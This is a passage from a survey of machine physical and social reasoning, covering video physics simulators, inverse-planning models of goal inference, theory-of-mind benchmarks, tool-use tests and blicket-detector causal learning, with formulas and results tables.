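The simulator calculates motion between collisions directly instead of in many small steps. An object that starts sliding at speed *v* and has friction coefficient *μ* stops after *v*/(*μg*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second with *μ* = 0.2, it slides about 25 cm and stops after about half a second.

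In a collision, each object receives an equal and opposite push of size

*J* = (1 + *e*)*u* / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂).

Here *u* is the speed at which the objects approach each other, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, and *e* is their bounciness, from 0 to 1. If an object moving at 1 metre per second hits an identical object at rest and *e* is 0.5, the first continues at 0.25 metres per second and the second moves off at 0.75. Doubling both masses leaves these speeds unchanged, so a video of the collision can reveal the ratio of the masses but not their actual values.

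Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using 100 videos, to see which mattered. In the most informative test, they gave the language model the measured movements but did not let it run the simulation. Accuracy on alternative events fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy on predictions hardly changed, from 60.0% to 61.4%. The improvement on alternative events therefore comes from running the changed simulation, since an accurate record of what happened is not enough.

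Replacing PhysMind's direct calculation with one in small steps lowered overall accuracy the most, from 73.1% to 30.8%. A step-by-step simulation is hard to fit to a long video because small timing errors can change which objects collide. Removing the corrections to objects' positions and orientations lowered accuracy by about 25 points. PhysMind also improved accuracy with older language models, by 33 points with GPT-4o and 27 with Qwen3-VL.

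PhysMind's weakness in prediction shows the drawback of relying on a reconstruction. Yang and colleagues found that 92% of the 117 mistakes they examined arose while the system was building the simulation. For example, it merged two objects, got the time of a collision wrong, or made a small position error that later caused or prevented another collision. A system that extends the visible movement less formally may avoid some of these errors.

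CLEVRER also suits PhysMind unusually well. PhysMind's simulator handles rigid objects that slide in straight lines, fly freely or collide, and the only change it can make is to remove an object before the scene begins. CLEVRER contains mostly such movements, and its questions about missing objects require exactly that change. The simulator could not handle cloth or liquids.

The second test, Physion++, requires a system to work out properties that are not directly visible. For example, it might have to judge an object's friction from how quickly the object slows down, then predict whether it will touch another object. On 384 videos of rigid objects, PhysMind scored 59.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, compared with 49.0% for random answers. The two systems differ by only six videos, which could easily be chance. PhysMind's large advantage on CLEVRER did not carry over to this test.

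Some models match people's accuracy on video tests of this kind, but they apparently use different strategies. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found this difference by comparing models with people, using human answers from the Physion benchmark.

### Is generated video physically plausible?

Physics-IQ tests a video generator by giving it the beginning of a real event and comparing its continuation with what happened. The test contains 198 scenarios. The score, out of 100, combines measures of where, when and how much things move, and how closely the pixels match.

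Internò and colleagues report that three generators, including Wan2.1 with 14 billion parameters, scored only 19 to 20 when they started from a single image. The largest version of MAGI-1 scored 50 when it started from three seconds of video. The difference is unsurprising because a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

A video generator can continue the same opening in many ways. When Internò and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from the large MAGI-1 and used their measure of smoothness to choose one, the score rose from 50 to 64.5. Using the real outcome to choose the best one gave 72.9. MAGI-1 can therefore produce more accurate movement than it usually does. The choice of continuation made almost no difference to general measures of video quality, which suggests that how good a video looks is a poor guide to how accurate its physics is.

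Physics-IQ compares each continuation with one real event, so it may penalise an outcome that is physically possible but did not occur. LikePhys, the test by Yuan and colleagues, avoids this by using matched valid and invalid videos instead of having the generator make one. It measures how well the generator removes noise from each video to determine which one the generator assigns a higher likelihood. *PhiZero* (2026) explains that the generator makes an error whenever it gives the invalid video an equal or higher likelihood.

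According to Internò and colleagues, 12 generators got between 39% and 56% of these comparisons right. Eight of the 12 scored below 25% on videos of flags, so they usually rated the invalid video as more likely. Guessing would score about 50%, so the likelihoods from these eight must depend on some visual property that happens to favour the invalid videos.

Yoo and colleagues tested whether video generators favour possible events over impossible ones. They took a possible and an impossible video, blended their encodings for the part where the two differ, added noise, and used the generator to turn the result into a clear video. Their procedure also nudged the video towards whichever version it already resembled more. With the most noise, human raters judged 47% to 52% of the results from six generators to be impossible. With half as much noise, the figure was 61% to 70%. None of the generators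 showed a strong tendency to produce the possible event.

### Solving physics problems without seeing the physics

Language models do very well on written science exams, including graduate-level physics questions. An exam question usually states the masses, speeds and forces, so the model has to select the right principles and calculate. In a video, the model must first find the objects and estimate how they are moving. GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, even though the test requires no calculation.

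Vision is only one of the difficulties. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) removed it by giving language models control of a physics simulator that outputs positions and speeds as numbers. The models had 26 tools, including ones to push an object, advance time or add another object. They had to solve 105 problems by experiment, such as finding out which of two spheres is hollow.

A model that knows the textbook physics can work out how to tell a hollow sphere from a solid one by rolling both down the same slope. The hollow sphere accelerates more slowly because more of its mass is far from its centre. A thin hollow sphere accelerates at 0.60 times the rate of an object sliding without friction, and a solid one at 0.71 times. But to run the test, the model also has to arrange the slope, release the spheres, wait long enough and compare their positions.

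The seven models that Chan and colleagues tested solved between 25% and 67% of the problems. They reached up to 80% on easier questions that involved one principle and no precise calculation. Most fell below 30% on the hardest problems involving a single principle, where they had to choose each new measurement based on earlier ones. For example, a model might have to keep adjusting a slope to find the angle at which an object starts to slide.

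Combining several principles did not always make the problems harder. Chan and colleagues attribute most failures to answering too soon, exploring inefficiently or using the simulator's results inconsistently, rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge of physics.

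## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour, and how well do machines do it?

An observer can't see another person's goal and has to infer it from what the person does. The most fully developed account of how this is possible is inverse planning, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2009. The observer starts from the person's actions and looks for the goal that would make them a sensible plan, which reverses the usual process of choosing actions to achieve a goal. This relies on the rationality principle, the assumption that agents pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe.

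### Inverse planning step by step

Bayes' rule turns the idea into a calculation. For a possible goal *g* and observed actions *a*,

*P*(*g* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *g*) *P*(*g*).

The prior, *P*(*g*), is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. The likelihood, *P*(*a* | *g*), is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal and scales the results so they add up to 1.

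To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how people choose. If people always planned perfectly, a single wasted step would rule out a goal completely. Most models therefore allow for mistakes. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* uses the standard formula:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*′)).

Here *s* is the person's current situation, and the sum covers every action *a*′ available in it. *Q* is the negative of the total cost of taking the action and then following the lowest-cost route to the goal. The rationality parameter *β* is 0 for someone who moves at random, and higher values mean the person picks the lowest-cost option more reliably.

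Suppose a person stands on a grid with one possible goal four steps east and another four steps north. The two goals seem equally likely at first, and the person can step either east or north. A step east would leave three steps to the eastern goal, counted along the grid, while a step north would leave five. With *β* = 1, the probability of stepping east is *e*⁻³/(*e*⁻³ + *e*⁻⁵), or 0.88, for someone heading for the eastern goal, and 0.12 for someone heading for the northern goal. One step east therefore raises the probability of the eastern goal from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second step east raises it to 0.98.

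The same steps are much weaker evidence of the goal if the person is careless. With *β* = 0.2, one step east gives the eastern goal a probability of only 0.60, and all four steps give only 0.83. The result also depends on the prior: if the observer had initially given the eastern goal a probability of 0.10, one step with *β* = 1 would raise it to 0.45 and two steps to 0.86.

### Adding costs and beliefs

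People also differ in how much they want things. In 2016 Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that observers use a "naive utility calculus", assuming that others choose whatever offers the greatest reward minus cost. If someone walks past a cup two metres away to fetch another six metres away, and each metre takes one unit of effort, the far cup is probably worth at least four units more to them. If the near cup is behind a locked door, an observer can't infer that preference from the same walk.

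People plan based on beliefs that may be wrong. In 2017 Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to beliefs, using scenes in which a person looks for a food truck that may or may not be there. The observer must consider combinations of a goal and a belief. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate the probability of each combination. At every step, they multiply the chance of the action given the goal and current belief by the chance of that belief given what the person has just seen.

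*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses an example to show why beliefs matter. A person walks through several rooms with Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants, goes far enough to see whether the Japanese one is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The same walk suggests different preferences depending on what the person learned. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second best. If it is open, the person probably has no strong preference, because somebody who preferred Japanese food would have had no reason to turn back.

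The language model GPT-4o was given a list of 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. When it judged the hypotheses directly, it gave the correct ranking of the three cuisines a probability of 1.2% when the Japanese restaurant was closed. In a hybrid version, GPT-4o estimated only how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and ordinary arithmetic combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. The hybrid gave that ranking a probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. Two other ways of prompting GPT-4o increased its confidence that the person preferred Chinese food, the cuisine of the restaurant where the walk ended.

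### Odd goals or poor planning?

Inverse planning cannot use behaviour alone to separate what an agent wants from how well it plans, because many combinations of the two produce exactly the same actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018.

The person on the grid might want to reach the eastern goal and plan well. They might instead want to avoid it but reliably choose the worst action for doing so, or they might have no goal and a habit of walking east. More observations don't help, since all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as any other.

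The formula for noisy planning has a milder version of the ambiguity. It multiplies *β* by the cost, so a *β* of 0.2 could describe either someone who plans badly or someone who plans well but minds each extra step only a fifth as much.

Observers therefore have to assume something about either goals or rationality that they didn't learn from the behaviour. One assumption is the rationality principle, and another is that the goal is on a short list of plausible ones. These assumptions usually work well in everyday life, but they can mislead an observer about anyone with an unusual goal. If the list contains only destinations, a person who takes a long route to enjoy the view will look like a bad planner.

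### Association and simulation as rival accounts

People may not use inverse planning at all. An observer who has often seen people fill a kettle and then make tea can learn to expect tea whenever someone fills a kettle. This kind of association is quick and requires no model of planning, but it helps little when an action is new or when a familiar action serves an unusual purpose.

Another possibility is that observers simulate the other person's mind by imagining themselves in that position and asking what they would be trying to do. This should work well when the two people are alike, but it goes wrong when the observer forgets that the other person has different tastes or knows less. Simulation would explain why infants in some experiments seemed to understand reaching only after practising it themselves, although Liu and colleagues found signs of understanding without practice.

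The accounts overlap because inverse planning needs some way to predict what a person with a given goal would do, and observers may do this with their own ability to plan. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that people carry out the calculation in their heads. An experiment can more easily rule out simple association, by combining familiar elements in a way the observer has not seen before.

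### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) follows this approach, using short silent videos of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Its tests use the violation-of-expectation method. The observer watches eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then sees an expected and an unexpected ending. Two of the tasks adapt Woodward's experiment with swapped toys and Gergely's with a removed barrier.

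Gandhi and colleagues trained neural networks on 80% of about 28,000 examples, all with expected endings. The training examples showed the elements of the tests separately. In some, an agent travelled around obstacles to a single object, and in others it consistently chose the same one of two objects right beside it. The tests combined these elements by having the agent travel to the object it preferred.

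Stojnić and colleagues showed the same kinds of video to 58 infants aged 11 months in 288 online sessions. The table compares the infants' results with the accuracy of the networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested and of the Bayesian model that later solved the benchmark. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| What should be surprising | Infants looked reliably longer | Neural networks | Bayesian model |
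|---|---|---|---|
| After two objects swap places, the agent goes to the one it used to ignore | Yes | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| The familiar agent, and not a new one, changes objects | No | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| The agent changes objects although it can still reach its usual one | No | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| An efficient agent takes a needless detour | Yes | 93–100% | 95–97% |
| An agent wastes effort, given whether it did so before | No | 50–74% | 96.6% |
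| The agent fetches a key that it doesn't need | No | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The networks predicted efficient movement very well but mostly ignored preferences. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The network that scored 26% had learned where the agent usually went instead of which object it wanted. Some of the better scores are also misleading. In the task with the key, a network can do well by always predicting that the agent will go straight to its goal. In videos where a barrier blocked the way, accuracy fell to between 47% and 63%.

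The infants did not do well on most of the tasks either, reacting as expected in only two of the six. One of these two results was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), although it repeated a finding from a smaller experiment with 26 infants. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may have failed the task with the key because they did not understand what the key did. They also conclude that infants expect even a previously wasteful agent to become efficient. The evidence for this is weak, because infants showed no reliable preference in the task with the previously wasteful agent, and the conclusion depends on there being no significant difference between their responses in that task and in the one with the efficient agent.

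Stojnić and colleagues then measured how closely three neural networks matched the infants' pattern of surprise across the six tasks. The networks' typical error was between 0.30 and 0.49 standard units, while a baseline that showed zero surprise on every task had an error of 0.14. The networks failed to behave like infants, but the baseline's error was low partly because the infants' reactions were small.

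### What the successful model was given

The Bayesian model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark* applies inverse planning to a series of videos, updating its estimates of which object each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent acts. If two objects each start with a weight of 1 and the agent chooses the blue one eight times, the estimated probability that it will choose blue next is 9/10. For a new agent, the estimate returns to 1/2. If the preferred object is out of reach, the model considers only the others.

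The model rates a video as implausible if its estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency changes sharply, or if it cannot explain the agent's movements at all. It therefore learns an agent's habits from eight videos, as the tests require.

But its designers supplied almost everything else. The model received the position of every agent, object and barrier as symbols, not pixels. The designers also built in how agents move, what keys do and how to plan a route. They limited the possible goals to the objects, which avoids most of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and tuned the final plausibility scores on separate synthetic examples. A variant that first converted 3D scenes into symbols reportedly performed about as well on DARPA's version of the test.

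The high scores show that inverse planning can solve these problems once a system has a suitable description of the scene. They are not evidence that the model thinks like an infant, since it succeeded on four tasks where the infants showed no reliable reaction.

Tianmin Shu and colleagues published a related benchmark, AGENT, in 2021. It uses animated 3D scenes with a single agent, and partly tests whether observers understand that agents weigh rewards against the effort of getting them. Shu and colleagues checked the benchmark's answers against adults' judgements and proposed a Bayesian inverse planning model. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark* reports that this model generalised in a more human-like way than neural networks with little built-in structure. Gandhi and colleagues point out that AGENT's training and test scenes differ only slightly, while BIB requires systems to combine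 what they learned in different kinds of scene. This probably explains why a network trained to imitate agents did worse on BIB than on AGENT.

### Goal recognition by language models

Large language models learn from a great deal of text about what people do and why, so they might recognise goals without special training. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Each model received the rules, the starting situation, an average of about 14 possible goals, and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. It then had to choose the most likely goal or goals.

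The models were compared with a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Heating water, for example, is a landmark for making tea. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that appear in the observed behaviour, so a goal with three of its four landmarks observed scores 0.75. It then picks the goal with the highest score.

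| System | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-4o did no better with all the evidence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge of likely goals and failed to use the actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model than the leading commercial ones, used the evidence well. Its advantage with 10% of the evidence comes partly from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first place. GPT-OSS-20B named almost five goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3.

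The comparison between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 may reflect how much each model reasoned more than how capable it is. GPT-OSS-20B produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, most of them presumably reasoning, while GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200. The instructions also required the scores before any explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had little chance to work through the actions. Gusmão and colleagues did not test asking for the explanation first.

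The condition that looks hardest to a human reader, with a long list of actions, also requires little inference about goals. A system that sees every action can work out the final arrangement of the blocks and look for it in the list of possible goals. GPT-5.4 sometimes made mistakes in working out the arrangement, and in one problem it derived the wrong stack of ten blocks. Such a mistake is a failure to keep track of the physical situation rather than to understand intent.

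### Recognising intentions in video

In video, a system also has to recognise the actions. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a system on IntentQA, a set of questions about everyday videos. Some are about why a person did something, and others are about what the person did before or will do next. The system chose the right answer from five options on 85.2% of test questions. People scored 78.5%, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 57.6%.

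That does not mean it understands intentions better than people do. A version of GPT that never saw the videos got 51.6% right, far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the wording of the questions and answers contains many clues to the correct answer. The system had also trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset, so it could learn what correct answers tend to look like.

Rahimi and colleagues also tested a version without answer options, in which one model proposes up to five possible intentions and another picks the best. This resembles inverse planning, except that the second model learns to choose directly instead of calculating how likely the actions would be under each goal. On the test videos, the trained system scored slightly lower on all four measures than an ordinary video-language model without this training. These measures compare an answer with a reference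 text, so they may penalise a correct intention that is worded differently. Still, the results provide no evidence that the success with multiple-choice questions carries over to a robot that has to think of the possible goals itself.

### Combining language models with inverse planning

MMToM-QA tests whether systems can reason about goals and beliefs together, although each question asks about only one of them. Jin and colleagues made 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home, along with text describing the rooms and the people's actions, and wrote 600 questions, each with two possible answers. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, looks in a cabinet and closes it. The question is whether she wants a wine glass or a cupcake. She would probably have taken the glass if she wanted it, so the cupcake is more likely. The video shows the glass, but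 only the text mentions the cupcake in the microwave.

In 2024, GPT-4V answered 44% of the questions correctly. It scored only 4% on questions where a person opened a container and closed it without taking anything, apparently because it assumed the person wanted something inside. Jin and colleagues' own hybrid model scored 76.7%. It turns the video and text into symbols, then uses a small language model trained on simulated household activity to estimate how likely each action is given each possible goal and belief.

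Later hybrids need less preparation by hand. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which of the person's goals, beliefs and observations to consider. It adds one of these if the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and considering the person's beliefs makes one of them 90% likely. The uncertainty, measured as entropy, then falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so AutoToM includes beliefs if the penalty for the extra computation is below 0.36. Because this procedure favours certainty, it can produce a confident wrong answer.

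Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report the most recent results, from a hybrid called PIP-ToM:

| System | Beliefs | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 49.7% | 73.8% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% | 83.0% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
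| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 95.5% |

GPT-5.4 alone matched people on beliefs but scored near 50% on goals, no better than chance. It may have been guessing, or it may have done well on some kinds of goal question and very badly on others, as GPT-4V did.

PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done, and of how they learned it. This matters because the same behaviour can have opposite meanings. If Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet, she may be trying to help, but if she believes it is on the table, she is probably misleading him. PIP-ToM compares each possible answer with the relevant person's record and uses the result to raise or lower the scores in an inverse planning model.

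Liao and colleagues gave PIP-ToM and AutoToM the same reconstructed record of events, so the 12-point difference between them with GPT-4o comes from their reasoning, not their perception. Smaller models also improved greatly, with InternVL3.5-8B scoring 35% alone and 87.3% as part of PIP-ToM. However, PIP-ToM includes rules for interpreting particular types of question, which may not suit a situation that its designers did not foresee. On MuMA-ToM, a test about several people interacting, GPT-5.4 scored 85.5% alone and 94.6% as part of PIP-ToM, compared with 93.5% for people.

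The text-only version is harder for people too. They answered 74.0% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for Gelpí and colleagues' hybrid using GPT-4 and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone.

Hybrids are often too slow to follow someone's behaviour as it happens, because they have to evaluate many possible goals each time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to do the inference in a single pass. The model lists several possible goals with a probability *q* for each. Nobody has to tell it the true goal, because its reward depends only on how well the list explains the actions:

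*R* = Σ *q* log[*P*(*a* | *g*)*P*(*g*)] − Σ *q* log *q*.

The first sum rewards plausible goals that make the observed actions likely. The second part discourages the model from settling on one goal too soon. After one step east in the grid example with *β* = 1, complete certainty about the eastern goal gives a reward of −0.82, and equal probabilities give −1.13. The correct probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, give the highest reward, −0.69, so the model learns to approximate the answer from Bayes' rule. A planner or another language model supplies *P*(*a* | *g*) during training, and any mistaken assumption it makes about how rationally people act is passed on to the trained model.

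### Small changes and shortcuts

Language models can answer questions about other minds correctly for the wrong reasons. In 2023 Tomer Ullman altered a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", in which someone who cannot see inside should think the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Gelpí and colleagues cite this and a similar study as evidence that small changes can sharply reduce accuracy. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

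Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that systems can still score up to 99% on some tasks of this kind by exploiting accidental patterns in the tests. Questions about beliefs were more vulnerable than questions about intentions, because a system can often answer belief questions just by tracking where things are.

MMToM-QA's belief questions seem open to a shortcut. The correct answer is always that the person thinks the object they want is inside a container they are about to open, and that it is not inside one they have passed without going back. A system could learn these two rules without tracking what the person has seen. GPT-5.4's 98% on belief questions is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it appears, and its 50% on goal questions may be more informative.

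Liao and colleagues took 50 stories and varied where somebody moved an object and whether a particular character saw the move. When the character did not see it, their system identified the character's belief correctly 99% of the time if it kept separate records for each person, and 22% of the time if it did not. Both versions always identified the object's real location, so the errors came from confusing what was true with what the character knew.

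There is less evidence about small changes to goal questions. Gusmão and colleagues note that language models plan much worse when researchers replace familiar names, such as "block" and "truck", with meaningless ones. They have not yet tried this with goal recognition, so it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B's high score depends on knowing what people usually do with blocks and trucks.

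## Can machines work out what an object is for and what causes what?

Inferring someone's goal often depends on understanding an object's function. An observer who does not know what a key does cannot tell why somebody fetches one. Zhu and colleagues distinguish function from affordance, which is what a particular body can do with an object. A hammer has the same function whoever holds it, but its affordances depend on the user. A person can swing it to crack a nut, but if a robot with a two-fingered gripper copies the movement, the hammer may slip. The robot needs information about the hammer's effect on the nut so that it can look for a way to produce that effect with its own body.

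Some animals can also work out what an object is for. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to lift food out of a pipe. Rooks, their distant relatives, don't use tools in the wild but can in the laboratory, which suggests that tool use can come from general reasoning without a specialised instinct.

### Choosing a tool by its physics

Zhu, Zhao and Zhu (2015), in *Understanding Tools*, built a system that learns from one demonstration what makes an object useful for a task. For nut-cracking, it works as follows:

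1. The system receives a video, with depth measurements, of a person who picks a hammer from several objects and cracks a nut. It reconstructs the hammer's shape and finds where the hand holds it and where it touches the nut.
2. It calculates physical quantities such as mass, force and pressure for the demonstration. It does the same for many alternatives that it simulates, with other objects, grips, contact points and movements.
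3. It assumes that the person chose nearly the best option, and looks for the quantity that best explains the choice.
4. Given new objects, it simulates ways of holding and swinging each one and picks whichever produces the most of that quantity.

The system scores each option as ω · φ, where φ is the list of physical quantities and ω is the list of their weights. It learns by finding weights that give the demonstration a higher score than the alternatives.

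Suppose the person chose a 0.6 kg hammer over a 1 kg frying pan. Mass cannot explain the choice, because the pan is heavier. But if the hammer's head accelerates at 50 metres per second squared and the pan at 20, the forces are 30 and 20 newtons, so force can explain the choice. A stone looks nothing like a hammer, but it will rank highly if a hand can swing it with enough force.

The test collection contained 452 scanned objects, including ordinary tools, household items and stones. In one example, the system chose a wooden leg from the objects on a table to crack a nut. Forty people judged which quantities matter for each task, and mostly named force and momentum for cracking nuts and pressure for chopping wood. The system learned similar answers, but this agreement does not show that the objects it chose would work.

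The designers supplied the physical formulas and a set of human grips and arm movements, so the system's affordances are those of a human hand. The system also relies on the rationality principle, so if the person had picked up the hammer only because it was nearest, it could have learned the wrong quantity.

### Unusual uses for ordinary objects

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested whether language models can find a new use for a familiar object. Participants had to choose a replacement for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot helps, because tracing around its base makes a circle. In a control task, participants had to choose the object that goes best with a compass, and the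 right answer was the ruler.

| Participants | Chose the associated object in the control task | Chose the useful object for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would score 33%, so text-davinci-003 must have strongly favoured the wrong objects. Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from text alone may not be enough to discover new uses for objects. However, GPT-4 scored only nine points below the children and well above the other models, so the results are also consistent with the gap closing as models improve.

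Newer tests require more detail. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to catalogue about 3,800 household objects, with the physical properties and possible uses of each part. They then took a use, such as opening a sealed box with a key's rigid, sharp tip, and built a problem that it would solve. A model reads the problem and the properties of the available objects, and has to name the right object and part.

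Over about 14,000 problems, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. When they chose the right object, they also chose the right part 37% of the time. Guessing would succeed about one time in seven, because the catalogued objects have about seven parts each. The models also did better when the intended use was common.

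GPT-5.2 found the right object and part in only 18% of problems, compared with 26% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. This is surprising because GPT-5.2 had generated both the catalogue and the problems. It may be able to list a part's unusual uses but fail to think of them when it starts from the problem. Or some problems may have several good answers. A language model, rather than a person, checked that no other part would work better, and the main score counts every other choice as wrong.

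*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds pictures to problems of this kind. Instructing a model to list each object's parts and properties before answering slightly improved its solutions. But models could still suggest a plausible use for a part without checking that the part had the necessary properties.

### Learning how a lock works

Written descriptions of everyday objects may already contain the trick that a problem requires. To test whether someone can learn a new causal relation, psychologists therefore use invented devices. The escape rooms of Edmonds and colleagues, called OpenLock, are one example. In the basic version, a room has a door and seven levers, some of which do nothing. The player moves two levers and then tries the door. Three sequences open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. The levers follow one of two schemes:

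- Common cause: one lever releases three others, and moving any of those three unlocks the door.
- Common effect: any of three levers releases the same final lever, which unlocks the door.

*Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) explains that players must find every sequence because one alone would not reveal the scheme. Practice helped people even when a later room had an extra lever and followed the other scheme, but most deep reinforcement learning programs of 2018 to 2020 did worse after practice than without it.

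In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the basic version, describing the room in text. In a second experiment, they also gave the models all the solutions to another room with the same scheme but a different arrangement of levers. The comparison figures come from 80 people in the original study, who had played the earlier rooms themselves.

| Player | Common-cause rooms solved | Common-effect rooms solved | Average attempts without earlier solutions | Average attempts after earlier solutions |
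|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 65% | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 67% | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68% | 87% | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 86% | 19.4 | 17.3 |

The models were at least as good as people at working out a single room, but only people and Gemini improved reliably overall in the second experiment. People needed 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0 to find even the first solution, while no model improved reliably at that stage. But after finding one solution, Gemini needed only 1.1 attempts to find the next, compared with 3.3 without the earlier solutions.

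Xiang and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in kind, because people apply an abstract scheme immediately, whereas models first have to connect it to the new levers. The experiment does not establish this. If each sequence uses two different levers, there are 42 possible sequences, and three open the door under either scheme. Knowing the scheme therefore doesn't make a first guess more likely to succeed, although it may help a player interpret which levers move. People may also have been faster because they had practised with the controls. The scheme helps most after the first solution, which is when Gemini improved, because a player in a common-cause room can then keep the first lever and change the second.

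Pictures made the task harder for some models. GPT-5.2 solved only 39% of common-cause rooms and 10% of common-effect rooms when given pictures instead of text. Gemini still solved every room.

### Finding out which objects set off a machine

A simpler test is the "blicket detector", which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them together. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

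With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 32 possible explanations. Researchers measure the value of a test by its information gain, log₂(*N* before/*N* after), where *N* is the number of explanations that still fit. A test that reduces *N* from 32 to 16 provides one bit. Since the machine can only be on or off, no test can provide more than one bit on average, so a learner needs about five good tests to find the right explanation.

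Adults tend to assume an OR rule. When they watch someone else's tests, they often miss an AND rule that four-year-olds infer from the same evidence. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in language models playing a text version of the game. The models did worse with AND rules than with OR rules, and worse still when there were eight objects instead of four.

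A program that always chose the most informative action solved both OR and AND rules perfectly, in a similar number of steps, so AND rules are not inherently harder. A learner who tests each object alone will quickly identify the blickets under an OR rule, but will see nothing happen under an AND rule. A learner who starts with every object on the machine and removes one at a time will identify the blickets quickly under an AND rule, but not under an OR rule.

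Poor testing explained only some of the models' mistakes. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal program's results for eight objects, most models still made mistakes with AND rules. The researchers then had models list many possible explanations, treat them as equally likely and choose actions to eliminate as many as possible. With enough explanations on the list, the models did equally well with both kinds of rule. This suggests they could reason about AND rules but rarely considered them.

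In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), both people and models chose their own tests. Two of the four objects set off the machine. The table shows how often people and each model found both the right objects and the right rule, based on 51 people or 24 trials of each model per rule.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
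| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

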